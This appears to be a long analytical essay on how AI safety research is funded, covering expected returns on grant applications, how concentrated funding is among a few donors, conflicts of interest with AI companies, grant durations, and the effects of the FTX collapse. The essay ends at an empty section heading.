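### What an application is worth

Applying can be worthwhile despite a low success rate if the grants are large or the form is short. At grantmaking.ai, 33 of 581 applications won a total of $1 million, which averages $30,303 per grant and about $1,700 per application.

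For the Alignment Project, the expected award per application is about £34,000, or 60/800 × £450,000. The £450,000 is the whole £27 million divided equally among the 60 projects. AISI gives £27 million as the total funding available and does not break it down by project, so the true average may be lower.

To compare these amounts, an applicant also needs to know how long each application takes. This table uses invented hours, with five for a small grant. For the Alignment Project, it uses 40 hours for the first stage and another 80 for the one applicant in eight who reached the second, an average of about 50 per applicant.

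| Programme | Average value of an application | Assumed hours | Value per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility Research Fund | $1,300 | 5 | $260 |
| grantmaking.ai | $1,700 | 5 | $340 |
| LTFF, 2023–24 | $7,600 | 5 | $1,500 |
| Alignment Project | £34,000 | 50 | £680 |

On these assumptions, all four were worth applying to, and the LTFF was by far the best use of an applicant's time. Its closure therefore hurt applicants more than one would expect from the number of grants it made. But someone who needs 20 hours to write a convincing proposal for grantmaking.ai would get only about $85 an hour.

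Grant recipients have to do the research they are paid for. For a person who needs $80,000 a year, $1,700 covers about a week of living costs. An average return of one week's funded research justifies spending an afternoon on the form, but not a fortnight. The Alignment Project's £34,000 is worth less to each applicant than the table implies, because it has to be split among everyone on a team and cover equipment and other costs.

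Academics often spend more time on applications for each award they win. If an NIH application took the 38 working days that applicants reported in the Australian study, a 13% success rate would mean about 290 working days of writing per award, more than a full working year. However, an NIH grant can support a laboratory for several years, and many applicants draw a university salary while writing proposals.

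Averages also don't show the risk to each applicant. At a 5.7% success rate, an applicant would need 12 independent attempts to have a better than even chance of at least one grant. Most applications receive nothing, which matters much more to a person living on savings than to a professor with a permanent post.

### Whether money or good applicants are scarcer

Some people in AI safety think the field has plenty of money but too few good projects to fund. If they are right, low success rates would mostly reflect weak applications. Others think good researchers are going without support. Which view is right affects what a rejected applicant should conclude, and whether new donors should give to existing funds or try to create new organisations.

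At the average grant size, funding the other 58 projects that reviewers endorsed in the grantmaking.ai round would have cost about $1.8 million more, or about 0.1% of what AI safety philanthropists expect to give in 2026. These projects went unfunded because of a shortage of money, or at least of money that anyone was willing to give out in small amounts.

This doesn't prove that the whole field is short of money. The round's $1 million budget was fixed, so it was bound to run out if enough decent projects applied. A reviewer may also endorse a project while believing that the same money would do more good elsewhere.

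Harms also thought many more applicants deserved money than he could support, and he publicly listed nine of them for other funders to consider. Funding all of the roughly 19 promising applications at the average request of about $30,000 would have cost around $570,000, over four times what he had.

The LTFF's history is stronger evidence, because the fund's standard changed with the amount of money it had. Zhang and colleagues report that the fund raised its bar at the end of 2022, when money for this kind of work became scarcer. It raised the bar several more times as its own reserves ran low, and the bar peaked around September 2023. Donations then recovered, helped by Open Philanthropy, which gave two dollars for every dollar from other donors, and the bar fell to about its early 2023 level. By April 2024, the fund's managers expected to accept proposals like the hypothetical ones it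 had published as examples of narrow rejections.

A researcher who applied in September 2023 could therefore fail with a proposal that would have passed seven months later. *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*, a 2023 essay, argued that researchers were entering the field faster than funders, and that this might or might not last. It also argued that a shortage of money made grants for training newcomers harder to justify, since funders already had more researchers than they could support.

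*What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving, a large funder, rejected some proposals that were plausibly good enough to fund and left others waiting too long, mostly because it had too few staff to evaluate them. Julian Hazell worked there as a grantmaker for two and a half years and recalls seeing such proposals regularly. He estimates that only 30 to 60 people in the world investigate AI safety grants full-time, and he thinks a shortage of money or ideas is still a long way off. If he is right, a rejection from a large funder may mean only that nobody had time to evaluate the application properly.

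A commenter on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* questioned whether grantmakers are overloaded. The commenter guessed that about 1,400 people work on AI safety and 50 on grantmaking, or one grantmaker for every 28 people in the field. Many of those 28 work for companies or governments and don't need grants. A typical organisation has about ten staff, so each grantmaker would have roughly three grants to manage.

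A Coefficient Giving employee replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that the comparison should include people who could work on AI safety if funded, because finding them takes up much of a grantmaker's time. This is a reasonable answer for a funder trying to create new organisations, but it does less to explain why a good application from somebody already in the field should wait. Another commenter asked why Coefficient Giving didn't investigate less thoroughly. A grantmaker replied that funders already seemed to be investigating less thoroughly than a year earlier.

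Good organisations can also miss out on money for less obvious reasons. According to the post, some deliberately limit how much they take from Coefficient Giving to avoid relying on one donor. Others may have found a use for more money soon after their last grant, but Coefficient Giving's staff can't reopen every case a few months later. Neither reason means that the organisations are weak or that donors lack money.

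Training fellowships provide the best evidence that suitable people are scarce, though it is ambiguous. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) reports that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, yet many also leave places unfilled. Lack of money presumably doesn't explain every rejection at programmes with empty places. They may have too few applicants who meet their standard, or their standard may be too high. The review raises the second possibility as a concern, because reviewers with thousands of applications have little time for each and may miss good people.

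The same review finds plenty of junior researchers but too few senior ones who can mentor them. It estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish fellowships in 2026. Organisations can't take on that many beginners without experienced managers, so they look for people who can already work with little supervision. A beginner may therefore have a very low chance of success despite reports of a talent shortage, while an experienced researcher who wants to start an organisation may find several funders interested.

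Both sides are probably right about the part of the field they know. Coefficient Giving wants people who can use millions of dollars, and few can. For projects that need $30,000, the grantmaking.ai and Corrigibility Research Fund rounds each attracted more than twice as many promising proposals as they could fund. Giving the largest funders more money wouldn't necessarily help these small projects, because funders short of staff prefer bigger grants.

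Lightcone Commons could be a better test than either of these rounds. It imported applications from grantmaking.ai and expected to give away $45 million in its first round, 45 times as much as grantmaking.ai had. If its evaluators funded most of the 58 projects that missed out in July, those projects had mainly lacked a funder with enough money, but if they rejected most, the reviewers' endorsements were probably too generous.

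## Dependence on a few funders

Coefficient Giving gave about 72% of the AI safety money that thirteen major philanthropic funders handed out in 2025. Its share is forecast to fall to about 54% in 2026. Most independent researchers never apply to Coefficient Giving, but its money reaches them through smaller funds, training programmes and the organisations they hope to work for.

### How concentrated the money is

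The concentration index is the sum of the squared shares of all funders. On the 2025 totals in Manifund's bulletin, Coefficient Giving's share of 0.722 contributes 0.522. Longview Philanthropy, the next largest, has a share of 0.106 and contributes 0.011, and the other six funders with a recorded total add about 0.008 together. The index is therefore 0.54. Dividing 1 by the index gives the equivalent number of equal-sized funders, 1.8.

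American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated when the index is above 0.18. In 2025, the index for AI safety funding was three times that level. The authorities chose the threshold for judging company mergers, so it's only a rough guide to philanthropy.

The forecasts for 2026 give an index of 0.33, equivalent to three equal funders. Much of the improvement comes from Manifund's uncertain estimate of $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation. Without it, the index would be 0.42. The $1 billion for Coefficient Giving is also uncertain, because Manifund describes it as an allocation to catastrophic risks, which could include pandemics. If $200 million of it went to risks other than AI, the index would be 0.28.

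| Way of counting | Largest share | Index | Equivalent number of equal funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 72% | 0.54 | 1.8 |
| 2025, with Coefficient Giving's own figure of $351M | 69% | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| Expected 2026 | 54% | 0.33 | 3.0 |
| Expected 2026, without the OpenAI Foundation | 62% | 0.42 | 2.4 |
| Expected 2026, with $800M from Coefficient Giving | 48% | 0.28 | 3.5 |

The index can fall even when the field is worse off. If Coefficient Giving halved its 2026 giving and other funders kept to their plans, the index would fall from 0.33 to 0.21, but the field would lose $500 million.

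### Counting donors

Several of these funders share donors. Dustin Moskovitz, who funds Coefficient Giving with Cari Tuna, is also providing $29.03 million of the $63.13 million that SFF recommended in its main 2026 round. He was expected to give about $5 million in the first round of Lightcone Commons, and $10 million over the first year if it went well. If we count all of that with Coefficient Giving's money, Moskovitz and Tuna account for about 56% of the 2026 total, and the index rises from 0.33 to 0.35. This slightly overstates their share, because Coefficient Giving has some other donors.

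The change barely moves the index, but it makes the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) less of a separate source of money. In 2025, according to SFF, its twelve evaluators worked for a single funder, Jaan Tallinn. In 2026, Moskovitz was paying for 46% of the main round. If he lost his money or his interest in AI safety, Coefficient Giving and nearly half of SFF's main round would both be at risk. BlueDot Impact might be too, since $25.6 million of the $71 million it has raised came from one three-year Coefficient Giving grant.

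Several funds with different names also draw on Tallinn's money. The tentative funder list for Lightcone Commons included $10 million from him, on condition that others gave another $10 million. He is also one of the philanthropic backers of the AI Safety Fund, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Even the LTFF, which collected donations from the public, once relied heavily on him. *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021) reports that it received $675,000 from Tallinn through SFF, equal to more than two-thirds of the $982,469 it gave out that July.

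Funders that share a donor can still judge projects independently. SFF's evaluators decide where Moskovitz's SFF money goes, and Coefficient Giving's staff make their own decisions, so a project that one turns down can still get his money through the other. Counting donors therefore understates an applicant's options.

The funds also share some of their judges. Nate Soares and Zvi Mowshowitz both evaluated applications for SFF in 2025. Manifund lists both as evaluators for Lightcone Commons, along with Lowe Lundin, who runs the Transformative AI Fund, and Caleb Parikh, who advises that fund. JueYan Zhang runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and sits on the advisory board of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme. A researcher who applies to three funds may get the same person's opinion twice, and an index based on dollars doesn't measure this overlap.

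### The funders an individual can apply to

Coefficient Giving mostly finds its own grantees, so independent researchers have more reason to look to the six listed funders that take general applications: SFF, Lightcone Commons, BlueDot, the GTR AI Safety Fund, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund. Together they expect to give about $142 million in 2026. SFF has the largest share, at 45%, and the index for the six is 0.32, almost the same as for the whole field.

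About 55% of that $142 million comes from Tallinn and Moskovitz, if both gave Lightcone Commons the amounts announced at its launch. They may have given more, since the round grew from an expected $15–25 million to about $45 million and the site no longer publishes most funders' contributions.

Much of SFF's and Lightcone Commons' money will go to organisations. The other four funders expect to give $33 million, and their index is 0.28. In 2025 only Manifund and the LTFF were giving small grants on any scale, and their index was about 0.7. That figure overstates the problem, because Manifund's regrantors each make their own decisions, but researchers had far fewer places to apply than they do now.

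An individual researcher's funding is usually more concentrated than any of this. Someone living on a single grant has one funder, so their personal index is 1. The same is true of an employee of an AI company, who depends entirely on one employer. Unlike the grant, though, the employee's job has no fixed end date.

### Fields that lean on one source

American biomedical science also depends on one big funder. The US health department, mostly through the NIH, pays for about 30% of all research at American universities and a much larger share of their biomedical research. A professor of public health whose salary comes from four NIH grants still depends on a single funder.

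The NIH has 27 institutes and centres, most of which award grants from their own budgets, so its funding decisions are less centralised than they appear. The largest, the National Cancer Institute, has about 15% of the money, so a Herfindahl index of concentration calculated across the institutes can't be higher than 0.15. Hundreds of panels review the applications, so an idea that one panel dislikes may do better with another, and no panel member can end NIH support for a whole subject.

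A government can change the terms of its funding for everybody at once. In 2025 the NSF recommended a $1.5 million grant to the Python Software Foundation, the nonprofit behind a widely used programming language, to improve the security of its software. *The PSF has withdrawn a $1.5 million proposal* (Willison, 2025) reports that the foundation turned the money down. The agreement would have required it to affirm that it ran no programmes promoting diversity, equity and inclusion. The grant was equal to more than a quarter of the foundation's annual budget, which is under $6 million.

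Complying with a funder's demands doesn't always protect a grant. In July 2025, the US health department told dozens of organisations with teen pregnancy prevention grants that their materials had to follow several of President Trump's executive orders. One Texas grantee revised 11 programmes to comply. A year later, the department cancelled grants anyway (Simmons-Duffin, 2026, *Trump administration abruptly cancels grants for teen pregnancy prevention*). Those grants paid for services, not research, but universities were among the recipients.

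Malaria research is a better comparison for a field with one very rich donor. Surveys of spending on neglected diseases have typically put the Gates Foundation's share of malaria research funding at around a fifth to a quarter, with the NIH's share at least as large. That was still enough to worry Arata Kochi, then head of the World Health Organization's malaria programme. In a memo that became public in 2008, he complained that leading malaria scientists had become a "cartel" whose funding was linked through the foundation. He thought this made it hard to get independent reviews of their work. The foundation's defenders replied that it had revived a field other donors had neglected, and that it used outside experts. Coefficient Giving's share of AI safety funding in 2025 was about three times the Gates Foundation's share of malaria research funding, and AI safety has no equivalent of the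 NIH to balance it.

The Foundational Questions Institute funds physics research on subjects that public agencies have often been reluctant to support, such as the nature of time. It started in 2005 with several million dollars from the John Templeton Foundation, whose interest in the relationship between science and religion made some physicists suspicious. Physicists who disliked the arrangement could choose not to apply, because most had university salaries either way. An independent AI safety researcher with doubts about the main donors has fewer other sources of income.

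People at the NIH hold varied opinions about what to fund, but all the money depends on the federal government. AI safety funders also have some variety of opinion, since Coefficient Giving has 43 people on AI-focused teams and SFF deliberately lets its evaluators disagree, but a couple of donors can overrule all of them. Congress reviews a public agency's budget in public every year, and universities and patients' groups can lobby for it, whereas nobody has a similar chance to argue when a private donor changes their mind.

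### Concentration among recipients

Large funders can also concentrate money on a few recipients. Coefficient Giving recently awarded $160 million to Resolution, more than $70 million to Redwood Research and $68 million to Epoch AI. These awards total almost $300 million, or 30% of what Coefficient Giving expects to give in 2026, though the Redwood and Epoch awards cover several years. The same money would pay for about 5,000 career transition grants of BlueDot's average size. However, the field may not have 5,000 suitable applicants, and some research needs a large team and a lot of computing power.

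*Inequalities in the distribution of National Institutes of Health research project grant funding* (Lauer and Roychowdhury, 2021) found that NIH money became more unequally shared among investigators from around 1998, when the agency's budget began to double. The trend had reversed only modestly by 2020. This is relevant to AI safety because the inequality began to grow as funding increased, and AI safety funders are now expanding even faster.

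Early luck seems to have a large effect on later funding. In *The Matthew effect in science funding* (2018), Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt compared early-career scientists who narrowly won a Dutch grant with others who narrowly missed it. The two groups had almost the same review scores, but over the next eight years the winners received more than twice as much research money, partly because the losers applied for fewer grants. Something similar may well happen in AI safety, since grantmakers rely on track records and unfunded researchers have to find other jobs before they can build a track record.

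Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen reviewed 92 papers for *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (2020) and found that most of the arguments favoured spreading money across more recipients. Many of the empirical studies found that output stopped rising, or rose more slowly, as grants got bigger. These studies mostly measured output in papers and citations, which would be a poor way to judge an organisation such as Redwood. Still, they are a reason to doubt that a $70 million grant produces a thousand times as much useful research as a $70,000 one.

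### When donors withdraw support

In 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna fund Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy), decided to stop funding several smaller areas that made up roughly 5% of Open Philanthropy's annual grantmaking. There was no full public list, but people who followed the decision named wild animal and invertebrate welfare, the moral status of digital minds, and groups connected to the forum LessWrong. Moskovitz explained in online discussions that he wanted to support fewer areas partly because each one took up attention and attracted criticism.

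A 5 per cent cut is small for a large foundation, but a research area that got nearly all its money from that foundation could lose nearly everything. The donors made the decision, so Open Philanthropy's staff could not use Good Ventures' money for a grant in one of these areas, even if they thought the grant was excellent.

One critic argued that the damage would spread to other donors. In the critic's view, early support for strange subjects, such as decision theory and the long-run future of civilisation, attracted people like Tallinn and the cryptocurrency founders Jed McCaleb and Vitalik Buterin. If the field became more respectable and less curious, it would stop attracting such donors. This is hard to test. Tallinn has kept giving, and several new funders have appeared since 2024, but the general excitement about AI might have brought the new funders in anyway.

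The break with the LessWrong groups was only partial. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum, was one of the organisations that lost Open Philanthropy's support, yet by 2026 Moskovitz was funding Lightcone Commons. This is consistent with him being willing to fund some work but not wanting his own foundation to have to defend every grant.

SFF withdrew its support from a single researcher much more quickly. On 30 September 2026 it announced its main-round recommendations, including a grant to John Wentworth, and on 3 October it publicly withdrew that grant recommendation. In an explanation quoted by Manifund, SFF said it had learned after the announcement of public statements by Wentworth that it found "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". SFF had already paid an earlier Speculation Grant, but the funders would not pay the rest of the recommended money. Wentworth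 no longer appears in the 2026 recommendations.

SFF gave Wentworth's public statements as its reason and did not criticise the research. A private donor is generally free to withdraw a grant for this reason, at least before signing a grant agreement. The US Constitution limits a public agency's power to cancel a grant because of the recipient's opinions. A professor who lost a grant this way would usually keep their university post, though an American company could often fire an employee for public statements. A published recommendation does not guarantee payment, so it would be risky for someone living on grants to sign a lease on the strength of one.

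### Money from AI companies

Some AI safety research depends on the companies whose products it examines. OpenAI put £5.6 million into the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, about a fifth of the project's total funding, according to the government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also contributed, as did public bodies from Britain, Canada and Australia.

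OpenAI has said that its contribution doesn't influence how AISI selects projects and only lets AISI fund more of those it has already vetted. Its £5.6 million would cover about 12 of the 60 projects at their average size. The arrangement is sensible because a company that can't choose the projects can't reward a friendly researcher or punish a critic. Some influence is still possible, since OpenAI could see what kind of research the programme supported before paying into it, and AISI has a reason to keep a large donor happy if it wants more money for later rounds.

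The UK government says an expert advisory board leads the project. Its members include a Google DeepMind research scientist and Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who joined OpenAI's board in 2024. These links don't show that anyone favoured a project, and a board of leading experts with no connection to the companies would be hard to assemble. AISI could make OpenAI's assurance easier to check by publishing who scored the proposals and how it handled conflicts of interest.

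The Astralis Foundation avoids the problem by refusing money from major AI companies, their employees, governments, and political parties active in AI policy. It says that no single donor dominates its funding. This probably makes it easier for Astralis to fund work on overseeing AI companies, which it is considering. But Astralis doesn't take unsolicited requests, so independent researchers can't simply apply for its money.

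Refusing money from AI employees may mean giving up a lot of funding if the expected philanthropy from OpenAI and Anthropic shares arrives. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* reports an estimate of $370 billion in new charitable assets. It names Coefficient Giving, which it calls a favourite of Anthropic executives, and the OpenAI Foundation as the two main vehicles. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares, in addition to its founders' pledges.

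Money from AI shares would make AI safety research less dependent on Moskovitz and more dependent on the price of those shares. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) uses the example of Redwood Research, which depends on a Coefficient Giving grant and investigated a breach of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, by OpenAI's agents. If much of Coefficient Giving's future money comes from AI shares, the budget for investigating AI companies will depend on how well those companies do. Coefficient Giving's chief executive told Semafor that guardrails for AI are a natural job for philanthropy because governments move slowly and "you don't necessarily want them [the companies] regulating themselves", but the new donors would be people who got rich from those companies.

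Older donors have similar ties. Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021, and Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research (now Macroscopic) also invested. Macroscopic and the funders backed by the other three, Coefficient Giving (Moskovitz), SFF (Tallinn) and Schmidt Sciences (Schmidt), gave about 85% of the listed AI safety money in 2025. That money did not necessarily come from Anthropic shares. Moskovitz's fortune, for example, came mainly from Facebook, and any of these investors may have since sold or donated their shares.

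The investments could make a donor reluctant to support work that would hurt Anthropic. At least one of these donors, Tallinn, has still prioritized work that could reduce the value of an AI company. His priorities for SFF's 2026 round include speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches. But outsiders can't see which grants a donor decided against, so these priorities don't rule out the possibility that the investments influence other decisions.

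In October 2026, Coefficient Giving announced that by default it and Good Ventures will keep no stake in the for-profit AI and biosecurity companies it invests in. They will donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets, so that Coefficient Giving can fund AI policy work without gaining financially from the outcome. Coefficient Giving has supported the charity for 15 years, according to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). The sums may be large, as Manifund reports an expected total of hundreds of millions of dollars in investments before the end of 2027.

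The policy removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but it covers only the companies that Coefficient Giving invests in and can do little about a future donor who still owns Anthropic shares. A foundation that cares about malaria may also be pleased when shares held by the charity rise in value, but this is a much weaker incentive than owning the shares itself.

Personal connections are harder to deal with. SFF's evaluators have traditionally declared conflicts of interest, stayed out of discussions about the organisations concerned and been unable to fund them. Other evaluators could still do so, because one evaluator's support is enough. When the LTFF put its remaining money into Lightcone Commons, which one of its own managers had started, Lightcone waived its fees to avoid the appearance of a conflict. A commenter on EA Funds' announcement approved but said fees were the smaller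 issue, because in such a small field many recipients will be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them. The commenter thought this was inevitable and acceptable as long as everyone recognised it.

### Whether funders change the research

The best evidence on funders and findings comes from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin, Mintzes and colleagues, 2017) combined comparisons of drug and medical device studies with different sponsors. Manufacturer-funded studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. The usual checks on study quality didn't explain the difference. A company might pass those checks and still favour its drug, for example by testing it against a weak alternative and reporting the result accurately.

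An AI company that pays for a test of its own model has a similar incentive. A philanthropist usually has no product to sell, so the risk is probably lower for most AI safety grants than the medical results suggest. But a philanthropist who gives away a fortune because they think AI might cause a catastrophe may be more convinced by a paper about deceptive models than by one that finds nothing to worry about. I don't know of a study that has compared the findings of AI safety research by funder.

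Funders affect which subjects people study. Fabbri, Lai, Grundy and Bero (2018) reviewed 36 studies in *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda* and found that companies tended to favour topics that could lead to products. In nutrition, for instance, this might mean more research on single added ingredients and less on whole diets. This could make a field lopsided even if every finding were correct.

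It takes a lot of money to make an established scientist change direction. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) examined how researchers responded to NIH grants for particular subjects and found that even a small move away from their usual work required substantial extra funding. If the same holds in AI safety, funders will influence the field mostly through whom they select. A donor who likes interpretability doesn't need to persuade anyone to switch to it, because interpretability researchers get grants and some of the others leave for different jobs. Selection is likely to be stronger for independents than for professors, who can continue with an unfashionable subject on a university salary.

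Some funders are open about what they want. The Survival and Flourishing Fund published Tallinn's guidance on philanthropic priorities with the call for its 2026 round. Such guidance saves applicants time, but it also encourages them to describe their existing work in the donor's terms. Survival and Flourishing Corp, the company that runs the process, says it doesn't want to recommend work that would "foreseeably inflame and coarsen public AI discourse". People will disagree about which campaigns do that, so a cautious advocacy group may tone down its plans without anyone asking it to.

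### Reasons for less concern

An organisation can protect itself by raising money from several funders. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does technical safety research, secured over $30 million in 2025 and expects to grow its research staff from 15 to more than 30. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) argues that having several funders helps it stay independent, offer long-term jobs and survive changes in funding. The funders it names are Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, SFF, the AI Safety Fund and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University.

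These five funders are partly connected. CSET began with a large grant from Open Philanthropy. Tallinn paid for SFF's 2025 round, and both he and Schmidt Sciences contributed to the AI Safety Fund, whose other backers include four AI companies and two more foundations. The five may also have given very unequal amounts. FAR.AI hasn't published how the $30 million divides between them, but if one gave 90% and the other four shared the rest equally, the index would be 0.81. Five funders are still better than one, because they are unlikely to all stop funding in the same month and each has assessed the organisation for itself.

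An individual can't easily copy this, because splitting an $80,000 budget between four funders means four applications and four reports, and perhaps a shortfall if one of them says no. Manifund's website makes splitting a budget easier, because several donors can contribute to the same public proposal, as four regrantors did for Timaeus.

New funders are the more promising answer for individuals. Few others were making grants in AI safety when the LTFF started in 2017, but EA Funds says that several have since set up programmes that make many grants. Some of these add more independence than others. The GTR AI Safety Fund brings in a new donor, Jan Beckers, and its managing director has called for "more independent capital". But BlueDot relies partly on Coefficient Giving, and the Transformative AI Fund started with money left over from the LTFF. McCaleb's Navigation Fund announced $20 million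 a year for AI safety, but Manifund reports that this seems not to have materialised.

Coefficient Giving, already a very large funder, is growing too. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* says that Good Ventures is eager to give faster. In November 2026 the two organisations committed another $3.5 billion to charities that the evaluator GiveWell recommends, mostly in global health. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, explains that they are speeding up partly to create projects that later donors can expand. If they also speed up their giving in AI safety, new funders could arrive every year without reducing Coefficient Giving's share much.

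Defenders of large private donors also point out that these donors can back ideas a committee would reject. Open Philanthropy was funding AI safety when most governments and universities paid it little attention. In its letter, Coefficient Giving says it wants to grow but stay willing to bet on neglected and "sometimes weird" topics. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan, Lakhani and Riedl, 2016) provides some evidence that expert review works against such ideas. In its experiment at a medical school, reviewers gave lower scores to more novel proposals.

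The record of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a rich private funder of biomedical research, supports the defenders too. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared the institute's investigators with similarly accomplished scientists who had NIH grants. The institute's investigators produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate, and their work explored more new directions. But the institute chooses scientists who have already done very well, employs them for years at a time and tolerates early failure. Independent AI safety researchers might be equally bold with that kind of backing, but most live on grants of a year or less.

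## How long funding lasts and what happens when it stops

A personal grant in AI safety usually covers six to twelve months of work, while many NIH grants run for four or five years and a permanent job has no end date. Independent researchers therefore have to secure new funding far more often than most scientists do. Since 2022, several of their funders have collapsed, closed or paused.

### Grant lengths and renewals

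| Kind of support | Usual length |
|---|---|
| Personal grant in AI safety | 6–12 months |
| BlueDot seed grant | 6–12 months |
| Alignment Project | roughly 6–24 months |
| AI Forge, second cycle | about 1 year |
| Schmidt Sciences' call on multi-agent safety | 1–2 years |
| NIH exploratory grant | up to 2 years |
| Coefficient Giving's recent large grants to organisations | 2–3 years |
| NSF standard grant | about 3 years |
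| NIH standard research grant | often 4–5 years |
| ERC Starting Grant | up to 5 years |
| Permanent post at a university or company | no end date |

In AI safety, the longer grants mostly go to organisations. For example, Coefficient Giving is supporting Epoch AI for three years, while the LTFF funded Logan Smith's interpretability research six months at a time.

Short grants let a funder take a chance on someone unproven. Explaining the Long-Term Future Fund's approach to renewals in a public question-and-answer session in December 2020, Adam Gleave, one of its managers, wrote that employers tend to avoid promising but risky candidates because firing people is bad for morale. A few months of funded independent work gives such a person something to show an employer. Short grants also let a fund try more people, though those it drops bear most of the burden. At $60,000 for six months, $360,000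 would support one researcher for three years, or let a fund try six people for six months each and keep backing the best.

Gleave expected most of the fund's grants not to be renewals, since many paid for retraining or a one-off project. The fund would renew a grant if the researcher had made strong progress and independent work was still their best option. But it tended to set a higher standard for renewals than for first grants, because it deliberately backed projects that would probably fail and didn't want to keep funding the ones that had. A first grant from a fund like this is therefore weak evidence that the researcher will get a second.

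The managers disagreed about whether people should stay independent for long. Gleave thought it was hard to do great work alone, and wanted a compelling case that no organisation would suit the applicant. Other managers worried more about the incentives inside organisations, especially universities. Asya Bergal, another manager, said she was excited about independent work partly because AI safety organisations had too few openings for everyone who could contribute. Oliver Habryka, a third manager, admitted that the process contained "a lot of unnecessary uncertainty and risk". The fund also couldn't afford many long commitments, because funding three organisations at $500,000 a year would have used almost its whole budget.

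### The chance of three unbroken years

Suppose a researcher lives on six-month grants and has an 80% chance of renewing each one. Three years of work takes six grants, which means five renewals. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of getting all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. On average, the researcher would get about 22 months of support before the first gap or the end of the three years.

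| Length of each grant | Renewals in three years | Unbroken support at 80% per renewal | At 90% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5 | 33% | 59% | 77% |
| 1 year | 2 | 64% | 81% | 90% |
| 18 months | 1 | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| 3 years | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The 80% renewal rate is invented, since AI safety funders don't publish renewal rates, and the result depends heavily on it. The result also depends on the assumption that renewals are independent, but in practice some researchers are much more likely to be renewed than others. If half of them are always renewed and the other half have a 60% chance each time, the average at the first renewal is still 80%, but 54% would stay funded for all three years. Nearly all of those would come from the half who are always renewed.

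If a second funder steps in half the time when the first says no, the chance of getting past each renewal rises to 90%, and the chance of three unbroken years of funding rises to 59%. This only prevents a gap if the second funder decides quickly. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 main round took 161 days from deadline to announcement, so someone relying on it to follow a six-month grant would have had to apply within about three weeks of starting work, with almost nothing to report.

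The calculation counts a one-week gap and the end of a career as the same failure. It also leaves out the possibility that a funder disappears and every renewal fails at once, which has happened in AI safety.

### The FTX collapse

The FTX Future Fund launched in February 2022 with money from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business and aimed to spend up to $1 billion that year. By June it had spent $132 million on 262 grants and investments, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of Reuters reporting (ABI, 2023). Regrantors distributed some of the money, including to many independent AI safety researchers.

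On 11 November 2022, FTX filed for bankruptcy and the team running its Future Fund resigned. In their resignation post, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had committed to. Employees of a bankrupt company can claim unpaid wages as creditors, but a person waiting for a promised grant may have much less to claim.

University researchers also lost money. Howcroft (2023) reported in *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* that a Cambridge student was among those who dropped out after an FTX grant fell through. Others tried to return their grants before anyone ordered them to.

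When a company goes bankrupt, the people managing its remaining assets (the bankruptcy estate) can try to recover some of the payments it made beforehand and share the money among creditors. In the United States, this is easiest for payments made in the 90 days before the bankruptcy, but it can be possible for payments made up to two years before. A researcher funded by the company could therefore lose next year's income and also receive a demand to return last year's, which they might already have spent.

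FTX's lawyers listed more than 1,200 charitable donations and pursued the largest first. The estate collected about $70 million from over 50 nonprofits without going to court, according to *FTX Examiner Report*, a post by Molly that draws on the work of Open Philanthropy's lawyers. FTX's lawyers had concluded that the smallest donations weren't worth the cost of further action, but Molly knew of many people with grants under $50,000 who had received letters demanding repayment.

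The FTX estate's deadline for filing these claims passed in November 2024, apparently without an extension, according to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*. A grantee in New Zealand commented that they still wouldn't be totally certain of avoiding a claim until that country's six-year limit ran out, but they thought a claim over such a small grant was unlikely.

Elizabeth, a freelance researcher, writes in *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite* that she received $33,000 from FTX to find and train research analysts, and had spent about 80% of it when the exchange collapsed. Stopping was easy for her because she was used to gaps between clients and had healthy savings. Someone she knows had quit a job and moved countries, assuming the FTX money would continue, and then had to pay to move home and start again. The difference between the two cases had little to do with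 the quality of anyone's research. These are anecdotes, however, and people who left the field altogether are less likely to write about it on its forums.

The FTX collapse also made other funding harder to get. The LTFF raised its standard for grants at the end of 2022, when people who had lost FTX money were applying to it, so it would have been a less reliable backup for researchers who had counted on it.

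### The Long-Term Future Fund's decline and closure

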